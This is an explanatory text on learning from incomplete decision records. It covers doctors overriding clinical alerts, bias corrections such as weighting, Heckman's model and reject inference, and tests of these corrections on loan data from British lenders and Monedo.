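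A company can learn how people respond to advice by randomly varying it, as researchers have done with a bail algorithm, but the results may not carry over to a different system. McLaughlin and Spiess used their trial to build a new set of rules, taking the recommendation for each personality type from whichever version of the algorithm had produced the most accurate decisions. If people always reacted to a given recommendation in the same way, the combined rules should do at least as well as every version tested. The combination was identical to a version called *Triage*, which scored only 78.8%. Chance may explain part of the shortfall, but participants probably also reacted to the rest of the advice and to how complicated it was.

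Noti and Chen found a larger effect of this sort in their own experiment, in which 1,096 people recruited online made risk predictions about defendants. Participants accepted the algorithm's estimate 30.5% of the time when they saw it for every defendant, compared with 68.3% when they saw it for a random subset. An acceptance rate therefore depends on how often a system gives advice as well as how good the advice is.

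### Clinical alerts and how often doctors ignore them

Hospitals have some of the longest records of ignored advice, because prescribing software often logs its warnings about doses and drug interactions. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites override rates of 46% to 96% from a systematic review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020). *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts.

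Some systems have lower override rates. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports rates of 22% to 29% in a sample of 46,212 alerts from Saudi Arabia. Rates also vary within a single system. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers that may not suit a patient's genes. Clinicians overrode 37% of them overall, ranging from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

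These figures don't all measure the same thing. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* warns that acceptance rates aren't comparable because they depend heavily on the setting and the method of measurement. The log may also end before the doctor's final decision. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, many doctors who appeared to accept an alert later re-entered the same prescription. The researchers therefore counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

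### Learning from overrides

Most research on clinical alerts treats overrides as failures to be reduced. Singh and colleagues propose using them as training data. When a clinician departs from the software's recommendation, they treat the decision as an expert's comparison, informed by knowledge of the patient, between the recommended action and the one taken.

A clinician can accept a recommendation, modify it or reject it. An acceptance may reveal little, since some clinicians accept almost everything. A rejection is useful mainly if the log shows what the clinician did instead, because otherwise the software can't learn what would have been better. Singh and colleagues consider modifications the most informative. If the software recommends 10 mg and the clinician prescribes 5 mg, the drug was probably right and the dose too high.

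The reason for an override determines what the software should learn from it. Singh and colleagues distinguish five such reasons and illustrate them mainly with SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs used for heart failure.

| Reason for the override | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the clinician knows something that the software doesn't | The patient admits to not taking their medication | The information that the software receives about patients |
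| Judgement: the clinician has the same information and disagrees | An experienced doctor sees a high potassium level and declines to start the drug | The model of which treatment is best |
| Workflow: the clinician agrees but can't act now | There is no time to counsel the patient until next week | Nothing |
| Protocol: a rule of the institution takes priority | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The record of local rules |
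| Capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug, so he refers the patient | The estimate of what this clinician can do, and perhaps the help on offer |

Clinicians don't normally label their overrides this way, so the software has to infer the reason. It might compare a clinician with colleagues or look for repeated overrides of one kind of advice. Singh and colleagues accept that many overrides won't fit neatly into one category, and would give each override a probability for every reason.

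The distinction between judgement and capability matters most for what is called *suppression bias*. Suppose that starting the drug is the right decision for a certain kind of patient. Of 50 clinicians, 15 are comfortable starting it. The other 35 aren't, because they lack the training, so they refer the patient to a cardiologist. A model that counts every response equally will learn that referral is better, and the software will stop recommending the drug.

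Singh and colleagues would prevent this by estimating each clinician's capability in each area of medicine and giving more weight to the responses of capable clinicians. In this example, each of the 15 responses would need more than 2.3 times the weight of each of the 35. The software would continue to recommend the drug and offer less confident clinicians help, such as a dosing schedule and a check of the relevant blood results.

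But the method estimates each clinician's capability partly by checking how well its current model of good treatment predicts their choices. If that model has already learned from the majority that referral is best, the method will rate the 35 who refer as capable and the 15 who prescribe as incompetent. Singh and colleagues recognise that this is circular. They would start from credentials and experience, and reject a finished model if the actions it rates highest go with worse patient outcomes. Using outcomes brings back the problem of selection, since clinicians may refer patients who are already sicker. They say the framework needs causal inference methods to deal with this, but they don't develop them.

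Experts can also share a bad habit, in which case giving them more weight makes the model worse. The correct decision can depend on who is making it. A drug that is right when an experienced doctor starts it may be wrong if the clinician present would miss a contraindication. A referral may then be the best decision for that patient, even if the clinic would do better to train its staff.

Once the software stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so the log contains no evidence that dropping it was a mistake. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing back such recommendations, and comparing the software's advice with clinical guidelines to find what has disappeared.

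The framework is not yet validated. Its numbers for suppression bias are hypothetical, and the paper contains no measured case, although Singh and colleagues write that tests of some predictions are under way. They are employed by a company called Altitude and developed the framework through work on a live deployment, so they have an interest in its success.

### What to log

The cheapest time to fix these gaps is before a system goes into use, because nobody can reliably reconstruct what a doctor thought before she saw a recommendation two years ago. A log that is meant to support learning from decisions needs five things:

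- The options shown to the person. These are easy to save when software presents a menu, though a saved menu doesn't show which items the person noticed. A chatbot's log usually lacks the answers that the system could have given but never displayed.
- The advice, along with its time and the version of the system that produced it. The log should also mark cases with no advice, so that a later reader doesn't mistake them for rejections.
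- The person's judgement before the advice. Asking for it takes time, but it may improve the decision as well as the record. In the earlier bail experiment that Noti and Chen reanalysed, participants were most accurate when they made their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's.
- The action taken instead, in enough detail to compare with the advice. For a prescription, this means the drug, dose, route and frequency. The log should cover the following days too, so that it catches a doctor who cancels an order and then enters it again.
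- The reason for any departure from the advice. Singh and colleagues warn that even ten seconds of form-filling is too much for a clinician who handles dozens of recommendations an hour, so they favour answers that take one or two clicks. "Not comfortable starting this drug" should be among them.

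## Weighting, imputation and selection models

A bank may be able to correct for the way its loan officers chose borrowers, even though it can't go back and record what they noticed. Weighting and imputation use only the bank's own files and assume that the recorded features explain who got a loan. Heckman's selection model allows for unrecorded reasons if they follow a particular statistical pattern. Newer methods add knowledge from outside the record, such as how common a disease is or what experts think would have happened.

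### Inverse-propensity weighting

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and their forms show whether their income is steady or irregular. Within each income group, a loan officer picks borrowers at random.

| | Steady income | Irregular income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 540 (90%) | 100 (25%) | 640 |
| Defaults | 54 (10%) | 40 (40%) | 94 (14.7%) |
| Weight of each loan | 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 | 1 / 0.25 = 4 | |
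| Weighted loans | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Weighted defaults | 60 | 160 | 220 (22%) |

If everyone had received a loan, 22% would have defaulted. The raw rate of 14.7% is too low because people with steady incomes are 60% of applicants but 84% of borrowers. *Inverse-propensity weighting* restores the right mix by counting each loan 1/e(x) times, where e(x) is the propensity, the chance of approval for someone with features x. The estimated default rate for n applicants is

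(1/n) Σ ZᵢYᵢ / e(Xᵢ),

where Z is 1 for approved applicants and 0 for the rest, so refused applicants add nothing to the sum.

This works because a share e(x) of the applicants with features x get loans, and dividing by e(x) cancels that share. The result is P(Y = 1 | x, Z = 1), the default rate among approved applicants with those features. If outcomes are missing at random, it is also the default rate among all applicants with those features.

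An engineer can use the same weights to train a model, by multiplying each borrower's training error by 1/e(x). The weights matter most for test scores and for models too simple to fit every group well. The bank usually has to estimate the propensities by fitting a model to its officers' past decisions, and errors in that model cause errors in the weights.

The cancellation also shows why weighting can't correct for a reason that nobody recorded. For applicants with the same features, the weighted estimate is the default rate among those approved, even if those refused would have defaulted at a different rate. The 1,000 identical applicants from earlier all had a propensity of 50%, so each loan would get a weight of 2 and the estimate would stay at 18%, although the true rate is 30%.

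Weighting also becomes unreliable when propensities are small. Suppose the bank had approved only 1% of the applicants with irregular incomes. It would have four such loans, each with a weight of 100, so every default among them would add ten percentage points to the estimate. If the other group defaults at exactly 10%, the estimate can only be 6%, 16%, 26%, 36% or 46%. The estimate would average 22% over many repetitions, but its standard error would be 9.8 percentage points, compared with 2.1 when the bank approves 25% of the group.

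Analysts often limit this instability by capping the weights, which brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 20, the four loans would represent 80 applicants instead of 400, and the weighted default rate would typically be about 13.5%. Weighting can't represent a group from which the bank approves nobody, because that group has no loans to weight.

### Imputation and doubly robust estimation

*Imputation* fills in the missing outcomes instead. The bank trains a model m(x) on its borrowers, uses it to predict the chance of default for every applicant, and averages the predictions. In the example, the model predicts 10% for 600 applicants and 40% for 400, so the average is again 22%.

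The bank has to keep these predictions as probabilities. If it fills in the likelier outcome for each of the 360 refused applicants, it will mark them all as good borrowers, because even those with irregular incomes have only a 40% chance of default. The estimate would then be 94 defaults in 1,000, or 9.4%, which is less accurate than the estimate from ignoring the refused applicants. Adding imputed outcomes to the training data also doesn't add new information. A model retrained on them largely reproduces its own earlier predictions, and a confidence interval calculated as if all 1,000 outcomes had been observed will be too narrow.

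Imputation doesn't divide by small propensities, so its estimates can look stable even where the bank has hardly any data, and nothing in them shows that the model is extrapolating.

The *doubly robust* estimator combines the two methods. It starts with the imputed average, then uses weighted borrowers to correct the outcome model's errors:

(1/n) Σ [ m(Xᵢ) + Zᵢ(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / e(Xᵢ) ].

Suppose the outcome model is poor and predicts 14.7% for everyone, or 147 defaults. Borrowers with steady incomes have about 25 fewer defaults than the model predicts, and borrowers with irregular incomes have about 25 more. After weighting, these errors become −28 and +101, so the corrected total is 147 − 28 + 101 = 220, or 22%.

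| | Correct propensities (90% and 25%) | Wrong propensities (64% for everyone) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome model (10% and 40%) | 22% | 22% |
| Wrong outcome model (14.7% for everyone) | 22% | 14.7% |

One correct model is enough because of how the errors combine. Let m\*(x) and e\*(x) be the true default rate and the true propensity. If outcomes are missing at random, the average error for applicants with features x is

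(m(x) − m\*(x)) × (1 − e\*(x)/e(x)).

The first factor is zero if the outcome model is right, and the second is zero if the propensities are right. If both are slightly wrong, the two errors are multiplied together, which makes the resulting error smaller. If the outcome model is ten percentage points off and the weights are 10% off, the estimate is only one percentage point off.

This makes it safer to use flexible machine learning models, which are rarely exactly right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses a related debiased estimator, based on inverse-propensity weighting, to estimate which combinations of accuracy and fairness any algorithm could achieve. The paper recommends the approach for regulators, who often have administrative data with many features and need confidence intervals they could defend in a legal dispute.

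A doubly robust estimator protects against a badly fitted model, but not against a hidden reason for approval. For the 1,000 identical applicants, the outcome model would predict an 18% default rate, borrowers would default at exactly that rate, and the estimator would make no correction.

### Heckman's selection model

Heckman tried to estimate the effect of the hidden reasons themselves. His basic model needs a numerical outcome, so let Y now be the bank's profit on a loan. The model has one equation for profit and one for approval:

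Y = Xβ + u

Z = 1 if Wγ + v > 0, and 0 otherwise.

X contains the recorded features that affect profit, W contains those that affect approval, and β and γ are coefficients to estimate. The term u stands for unrecorded influences on profit, and v for unrecorded influences on approval, such as the officer's impression of the applicant. Heckman's model assumes that u and v are jointly normal, with correlation ρ. The standard deviation of u is σ, and that of v is set to 1.

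If ρ is positive, the officer tends to approve people who are more profitable than they look on paper. Under joint normality, u equals ρσv plus noise that has nothing to do with approval. The average of u among borrowers is therefore ρσ times the average of v among borrowers, who are the applicants with v > −Wγ. For a standard normal variable, the average of the values above −a is

λ(a) = φ(a) / Φ(a),

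where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a. This ratio is the *inverse Mills ratio*. The average profit on approved loans is then

E[Y | X, W, Z = 1] = Xβ + ρσλ(Wγ).

An ordinary regression on approved loans omits the last term, the missing variable that Heckman identified. To include it, the analyst fits a model of approval to all applicants, calculates λ for each borrower, and then regresses profit on X and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ. To predict the profit on an applicant whom nobody has screened, the analyst uses Xβ alone.

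The correction is small for applicants who were almost certain to be approved, because the officer had little chance to select among them. It is 0.195 × ρσ when the approval rate is 90%, and 1.271 × ρσ when it is 25%.

To estimate ρσ reliably, the analyst needs a variable that affects approval but has no other connection with profit. This requirement is the *exclusion restriction*. Suppose head office sets a lending budget each month. In months with a large budget, officers approve 90% of applicants with a certain form and earn an average of $695 per loan. In months with a small budget, they approve 25% and earn $1,771. The difference in profit is $1,076 and the difference in λ is 1.076, so ρσ is $1,000. Subtracting 0.195 × $1,000 from $695 leaves $500, the average profit per loan if the bank lent to everyone with that form.

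The answer is wrong if the budget is related to profit in some other way, for example because head office cuts it during recessions, when more borrowers default. The bank can't fully test for this with its own data. The answer also still depends on the normal curve, since the bank has to extrapolate from a 90% approval rate to 100%.

Without an excluded variable, the model relies almost entirely on the shape of the normal curve. λ then depends on the same features as profit, and the regression can separate the two effects only because λ is curved while Xβ is linear. The curve is slight: between approval rates of 25% and 90%, λ falls by 1.076 but never departs from a straight line by more than about 0.12. If v were uniformly distributed instead of normal, the average of v among borrowers would be exactly linear in Wγ, the data would contain no information about ρσ, and any estimate an analyst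 got by assuming normality would come from that assumption.

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, also warn that the model is only weakly identified without further constraints. They add that yes-or-no outcomes, such as default, are even harder to model, because a model fitted without constraints may not recover the right coefficients.

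### Treating unanimous rejections as labels

Weighting cannot account for cases that experts always reject, because none of their outcomes are observed. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that experts are often most likely to be right in these cases, so a model can use the experts' decisions in place of the missing outcomes.

The method first trains a model to predict the expert's decision. In the child maltreatment hotline data, it takes the calls with less than a 5% predicted chance of investigation and adds them to the training data with the label "no placement", as though that outcome had been observed. The remaining calls have some overlap, so the method can then apply inverse-propensity weights to the investigated ones.

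De-Arteaga and colleagues compared a model trained only on observed outcomes, one trained on the enlarged data, and one that also used weights. All three performed about equally well on the real hotline data. The researchers attribute this to the small number of calls that workers were almost certain to screen out, which left the method few labels to add. In the partly artificial data described earlier, the added labels corrected the original model's failure on screened-out calls. However, the researchers had made all those calls harmless, so the workers' decisions to screen them out were correct by design.

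The method relies on experts usually being right when they agree. Suppose workers screen out 980 of every 1,000 calls of a certain kind, and 10% of all such calls involve a child who would later be placed outside the home. If the 20 investigated calls are typical, two of them lead to a placement, and a model trained on them learns the correct risk of 10%. Because the workers agree on screening out such calls, the method adds the other 980 with the label "no placement", which is wrong for about 98 of them and lowers the model's estimate to 0.2%.

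Experts may also agree because they have no choice. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the cases where judges agree unanimously might include defendants who are ineligible for bail. But their method assumes that each decision reflects a prediction of the outcome, which isn't true when a judge is applying a legal ban.

The same three researchers, with Vincent Jeanselme, developed the idea further in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Usually only one worker assesses each call, so the record doesn't show whether others would have agreed. The method infers agreement by checking whether a predicted decision depends heavily on the past cases of just a few workers. Where it finds agreement, it uses the workers' decision as the label, and elsewhere it uses the observed outcome.

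The journal version of *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* gives another reason to do this, the "construct gap". The recorded outcome, such as placement outside the home in the hotline data, may capture only part of what the decision is about. The revised method still can't distinguish shared knowledge from shared prejudice.

### Using known disease rates

Balachandar and colleagues use facts about the population to limit what could be true of untested patients. In their model, each patient has a risk score,

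r = Xβ + U,

where X contains the recorded features and U is a hidden factor, such as visible pain. The chance of disease rises with r. The chance of a test rises with αr + Xθ, where α measures how strongly doctors respond to risk, and θ captures other influences on testing, such as age limits or poor access to care. Heckman's model is a special case.

The model has two added constraints. The *prevalence constraint* sets the average disease rate to a figure known from public health research. Under the *expertise constraint*, some features affect testing only through risk, so their entries in θ are zero. A patient's height, for example, might affect her chance of cancer, but doctors shouldn't otherwise consider it when ordering a test. This is almost the reverse of Heckman's exclusion restriction, which requires a feature that affects selection but not the outcome.

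Balachandar and colleagues prove for the Heckman case that fixing one coefficient doesn't, on average, make the others less certain. In 200 simulated datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, both constraints generally produced narrower intervals and more accurate estimates, but the expertise constraint didn't improve the estimate of how much the hidden factor varies. The simulated data followed the model's assumptions, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when those assumptions are wrong.

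The researchers then applied the model to 54,746 women in the UK Biobank, a large collection of health and genetic data. The women were 45 or younger at the start. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and about 3% of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, based on published statistics. Given the 3% rate in the tested half, this constraint means that the rate among untested women must be about 1%.

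Without the prevalence constraint, the model's estimate of cancer risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts medical evidence. Routine screening in the UK starts at 50, so younger women who have mammograms tend to be at unusually high risk. The constraint prevented the model from assigning similar risk to untested young women.

Among tested women, 6.0% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.8% of the lowest fifth. Among untested women who came back for a later visit, the rates during the follow-up period were 4.1% and 1.6%. The researchers had withheld family history of breast cancer from the model, but it still inferred a larger hidden factor for women with such a history. Of the women in the top fifth for this factor, 15.6% had a family history, compared with 7.5% in the bottom fifth.

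These checks suggest that the model ranks untested women in roughly the right order, though its AUROC of 0.63 is modest and the women who returned may not be typical. They are weaker evidence about the predicted level of risk, which comes largely from the 2% figure. Published cancer rates count only diagnosed cancers, so they are affected by selection too. A bank would find it harder to use a prevalence constraint, because there is rarely a population in which everybody got a loan.

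### Asking experts what would have happened

Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes one case at a time, as researchers have tried with patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 specialists to review 1,431 patients treated at a single centre who had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. The specialists met by video in groups of three or four for an hour at a time, studied the brain scans and electrical recordings, and asked questions about the records. Each then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, using seven categories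 from no chance to more than 50%. The project took 1,032 expert-hours and produced 4,381 estimates.

All the experts put the chance of recovery below 1% for 36.2% of the patients, and at or above 1% for 15.9%. They disagreed about whether the chance was below 1% for the other 47.9%. Elmer and colleagues chose the 1% threshold because earlier research found that medical professionals consider it important.

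The study included two checks. When experts unknowingly reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later, the median difference between their two answers was zero categories. They also reviewed 30 patients who had recovered, without being told the outcome. Their median estimate was more than 50%, and no estimate was below the 25% to 50% category. This shows that the experts could recognise patients who did well, but it does not show whether they were too pessimistic about the patients who died. The experts knew that those patients had died, and had built their expertise in a field where withdrawing treatment hides many mistakes.

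*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* used these estimates to train models on almost the same group. It had 1,068 patients with known outcomes, of whom 726 recovered, and 1,429 with unknown outcomes. The researchers converted each expert's category into a probability and averaged the results for each patient. They then trained a neural network to minimise

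error on known outcomes + λ × (squared distance from the experts' average),

where λ here is a setting that controls how much the experts count, and has nothing to do with the inverse Mills ratio. A second setting gave extra weight to patients with known poor outcomes. The researchers also tested XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
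|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| XGBoost with expert averages | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, moderate use of experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, strong use of experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three neural networks have almost the same AUROC, so they rank patients with known outcomes about equally well, but their predicted probabilities are very different. For patients with unknown outcomes, the network trained without experts differs from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, mostly because it predicts much higher chances of recovery.

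Moving predictions closer to the experts' estimates made them less accurate for patients with known outcomes. Since 68% of those patients recovered, a model that predicted 68% for everyone would have a Brier score of about 0.218. Both neural networks that used expert estimates scored worse, partly because of the extra weight on poor outcomes. The strongest weighting counted each poor outcome 32 times, as if only 6% of patients with known outcomes had recovered. XGBoost with expert averages is a better compromise, although its predictions still differ from the experts' by 16 percentage points on average.

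Even the closest model is off by more than five percentage points on average, which is a large error when the threshold that matters to doctors is 1%. Averaging the experts' estimates can also hide their disagreements. If two experts say 0% and a third says 25%, the average is about 8%, which none of them believes. Elmer and colleagues warn that such an average may be meaningless if experts reason in fundamentally different ways.

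Nobody can tell which of these models is closest to the truth for the patients who died. If the experts are too pessimistic, a model that matches them more closely is less accurate, and doctors who rely on it may withdraw treatment from people who would have recovered.

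## Lending: the corrections tested on loans approved at random

Unlike doctors treating comatose patients, lenders can check their corrections by lending to some of the people they would normally refuse and seeing who repays. Few do this, because many of the loans go bad. The others have records like those of LendingClub, an American company that published its application files. For 2012, *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 loans with known outcomes and 337,277 rejected applications with none. The two groups' records also differ, because the amount on an issued loan may be less than the borrower asked for, while a rejected application shows the full request.

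A lender can't fill this gap with its own model's predictions. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a scorecard trained on approved small businesses in Malaysia and applied to 264 rejected ones. The scorecard rated 256 of them high risk, which the paper presents as evidence that the rejections were sound, but nobody knows whether any of those businesses would have defaulted.

In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) trained many versions of a scorecard and measured each one's AUROC on accepted loans and on a sample that represented all applicants. The rank correlation between the two sets of AUROCs was 0.013, so the results on accepted loans were almost useless for choosing the best version for all applicants.

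If a lender approves a random sample of applicants, the outcomes outside that sample are missing completely at random. A model's score on the sampled loans therefore equals its true score on all applicants, apart from sampling error, regardless of what loan officers noticed about the other applicants.

### How lenders guess the missing outcomes

Reject inference is the lenders' practice of adding refused applicants to the training data with estimated outcomes. The crudest method labels every refused applicant as bad, which trains the model to repeat past refusals. With a *hard cutoff*, the lender trains a model on its borrowers, applies it to the refused applicants, and labels those above a chosen risk as bad and the rest as good.

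*Parcelling* divides refused applicants into groups by predicted risk and randomly labels those in each group good or bad. If 20% of borrowers in a group defaulted, the lender might assume a rate of 30% for the refused applicants and label that share bad. This can correct for hidden reasons for refusal, but only if the lender guesses the increase correctly. *Driving Financial Inclusion Through Advanced Scoring with Alternative Data* (2025) still treats parcelling as crucial to scoring subprime borrowers.

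In *self-learning*, a model trained on borrowers scores the refused applicants, and the lender labels only those with very high or very low predicted risk. The lender adds them to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. An early mistake can spread, because each new model learns from labels based on the previous model's predictions.

According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some specialists attribute any benefit from these corrections to chance, while others think the corrections can moderately improve performance.

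### A lender that accepted almost everyone

The best early evidence came from a British lender that occasionally accepted almost every applicant to study them all. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, used 12,208 of its applications from 1997. They counted a loan as bad if the account went to debt recovery within 12 months. The lender also told them which applications it would normally have accepted, about two thirds of the total.

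A model trained only on applicants who would normally have been accepted had an AUROC of 0.782 on all applicants. One trained on everyone reached 0.784, so a correction could improve almost nothing. Inverse-propensity weighting lowered the AUROC to 0.777.

To study a stricter lender, Crook and Banasik built an artificial approval rule from the Scottish applications and applied it to the 9,668 from England and Wales. When the rule accepted only the top fifth, a model trained on those borrowers had an AUROC of 0.865 on other accepted applicants but 0.782 on all applicants. Selection made this model look better, whereas it made a good model look worse in the embryo example, so a lender can't assume that the error always goes one way. A model trained on all applicants reached 0.805, and weighting lowered the accepted-only model's AUROC to 0.737.

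Most of the strict lender's loss in accuracy came from not knowing what share of all applicants were bad. Its model classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for a model trained on everyone. If the lender had known that share, it could have reached 72.6% by moving only its cutoff. About 1,000 randomly approved loans would be enough to estimate the share to within three percentage points.

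In *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, Banasik and Crook (2007) used the same data to test the bivariate probit, a version of Heckman's model for yes-or-no outcomes. Under the strict rule, its AUROC was 0.784, the same as for an ordinary probit model. Combining the bivariate probit with weighting gave an AUROC of 0.750.

Their data also show why weighting failed. Of the 1,289 accepted applicants used for training, 167 looked like people the rule would refuse. After weighting, these 167 had to represent all 5,157 refused applicants, or about 31 people each. Only 10% of them were bad, compared with 39% of the people they stood in for. They were probably accepted because of details that the weighting model didn't capture.

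### Bias-aware self-learning

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, developed a more cautious form of self-learning. It doesn't try to label every refused applicant, because a wrong label can do more harm than a missing one. The method has five steps:

1. Filter the refused applicants with an *isolation forest*, an algorithm that measures how unusual a case is by how easily random splits separate it from the others. The lender trains it on borrowers, then discards the refused applicants who least resemble them, since predictions for those people are unreliable. It also discards those who resemble borrowers most, since they add little information.
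2. Draw a random sample of the remaining refused applicants and score them with a logistic regression trained on the labelled data.
3. Label only the extremes, with more bad labels than good ones, because refused applicants are riskier on average. In a sample of 1,000, for example, the lender might label the 20 safest as good and the 40 riskiest as bad. The score limits from the first round stay fixed in later rounds.
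4. Add these applicants to the training data and train the final scorecard with XGBoost.
5. Estimate the scorecard's performance on accepted and refused applicants together. Repeat from step 2 until performance stops improving, no extreme scores remain or the process reaches a set number of rounds.

The method uses XGBoost because it usually predicts better, and logistic regression because it can continue a trend beyond the values found among borrowers, which XGBoost's decision trees can't do. Logistic regression also produces fewer extreme probabilities, so it is less likely to give someone a wrong label with high confidence.

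### Bayesian evaluation

Step 5 needs a test that includes people whose outcomes are unknown. Kozodoi and colleagues give each refused applicant a *prior*, an initial estimate of the chance of default, which can be the score the lender gave them when they applied. They then use the prior to draw a random label for each refused applicant, so someone with a prior of 60% counts as bad in about 60% of draws. They combine these labels with the real outcomes of accepted loans and calculate the AUROC or any other measure. They repeat this with new draws until the average result stabilizes.

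This is imputation applied to testing, and it has the same weakness. It restores the right mix of applicants but can't recover reasons that nobody recorded. It also tends to favour a new model that agrees with the old scorecard, because the old scorecard supplies the missing answers.

Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that kept retraining its scorecard on the loans it had approved. When tested on past borrowers, the scorecard seemed likely to produce a bad rate of 1.4% among the loans it would approve, but the rate among new applicants was 21%. Bayesian evaluation cut the typical error from 20 percentage points to 9, and even with a poor prior it gave better estimates than ignoring refused applicants.

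### The Monedo trial

Kozodoi and colleagues then tested both methods on small loans that the company Monedo had offered in Spain. The data covered 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 rejected ones and 1,967 that Monedo had approved at random. Each application had 2,409 features. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. The bad rate was 39% among accepted loans and 66% among those approved at random, so the random sample contained about 1,300 bad loans.

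The file can't be a complete record of the same population. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the overall bad rate would have been only 58%. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's usual acceptance rate at 20% to 40%, so the file probably leaves out many rejected applicants.

The researchers trained scorecards on the accepted loans, with various corrections, and tested them on the random sample. The last column below shows what the bad rate would have been if Monedo had approved the 20% to 40% of applicants each scorecard rated safest.

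| Training method | AUROC | Bad rate among approved loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by credit bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Weighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

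Bias-aware self-learning would have prevented about 18 bad loans in every 1,000, compared with ignoring refused applicants. Most of the improvement came from the filter in step 1. The other corrections either did harm or made little difference.

The small differences in this table are less certain than they look. The published standard errors for AUROC are about 0.001, but they come from averaging 100 trials that reuse the same 1,967 loans, so more trials would shrink them without adding evidence. By the usual formula, a single AUROC of 0.80 on a sample like this has a standard error of about 0.01. Comparisons between models on the same loans are more precise, so the gain of 0.018 from self-learning is probably real, but gains of 0.005 may not be.

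Correcting the evaluation had a larger effect. The next table shows the typical gap between a scorecard's estimated performance and its actual performance on the random sample.

| Evaluation method | Error in AUROC | Error in bad rate among approved loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted loans only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Weighting | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Doubly robust | Not available | 11.7 points |
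| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

The doubly robust result shows that a method with good theoretical properties can still do badly in practice. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute the method's failure partly to having to adapt it to credit scoring and partly to the large number of features.

### Automated approvals and Heckman's model

Monedo's approvals were fully automated by a fixed rule applied to recorded features, so no unrecorded impressions affected them. This removes most of what Heckman's model is designed to correct. An accurate scorecard also makes the model's correction term hard to separate from the risk of default. The two-step version of the model did no visible harm at Monedo, but the bivariate probit performed much worse than no correction.

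Kozodoi and colleagues explored this in a simulation with three features, one of which the scorecard didn't have. They used that hidden feature to override a growing share of the scorecard's decisions. Heckman's model did very badly with no overrides, but it beat bias-aware self-learning once overrides affected more than 20% of applications. (The paper's discussion gives the threshold as 25%.) The researchers consider so many overrides implausible at a highly automated lender but possible at some banks. A bank can check its own override rate if it logs both the scorecard's recommendation and the final decision.

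Banasik and Crook had reached a similar conclusion by theory. They argued that the bivariate probit helps only when staff override a scorecard for reasons that affect repayment but are missing from the new model. If a bank always followed its old scorecard but can no longer use one of the features in it, outcomes are missing not at random. The bivariate probit still can't help, because the old scorecard explains every approval and leaves no hidden influence to estimate.

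### How much the corrections are worth

Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that correcting the training data has modest potential and that correcting the evaluation is much more promising. They estimate that better training adds $2.97 of profit per loan and better evaluation adds $29.27, assuming an average loan of $375 and a lender that loses half of what a defaulter owes. The second figure also assumes the lender uses the evaluation to decide what share of applicants to approve. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where the largest reported gain is 5.67%, because it is 7.8% of the average loan. The loan sizes and interest rates are based on US statistics, not Monedo's accounts.

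As in the earlier British studies, standard corrections to training achieved little, and there was less to gain when a lender accepted more people. In the simulations, where 30% of applicants were good, bias-aware self-learning helped only if the lender accepted fewer than a fifth of applicants. The positive result for this method is less secure, because Kozodoi and colleagues tested their own method on one lender's data, and three of the five researchers worked for Monedo at the time.

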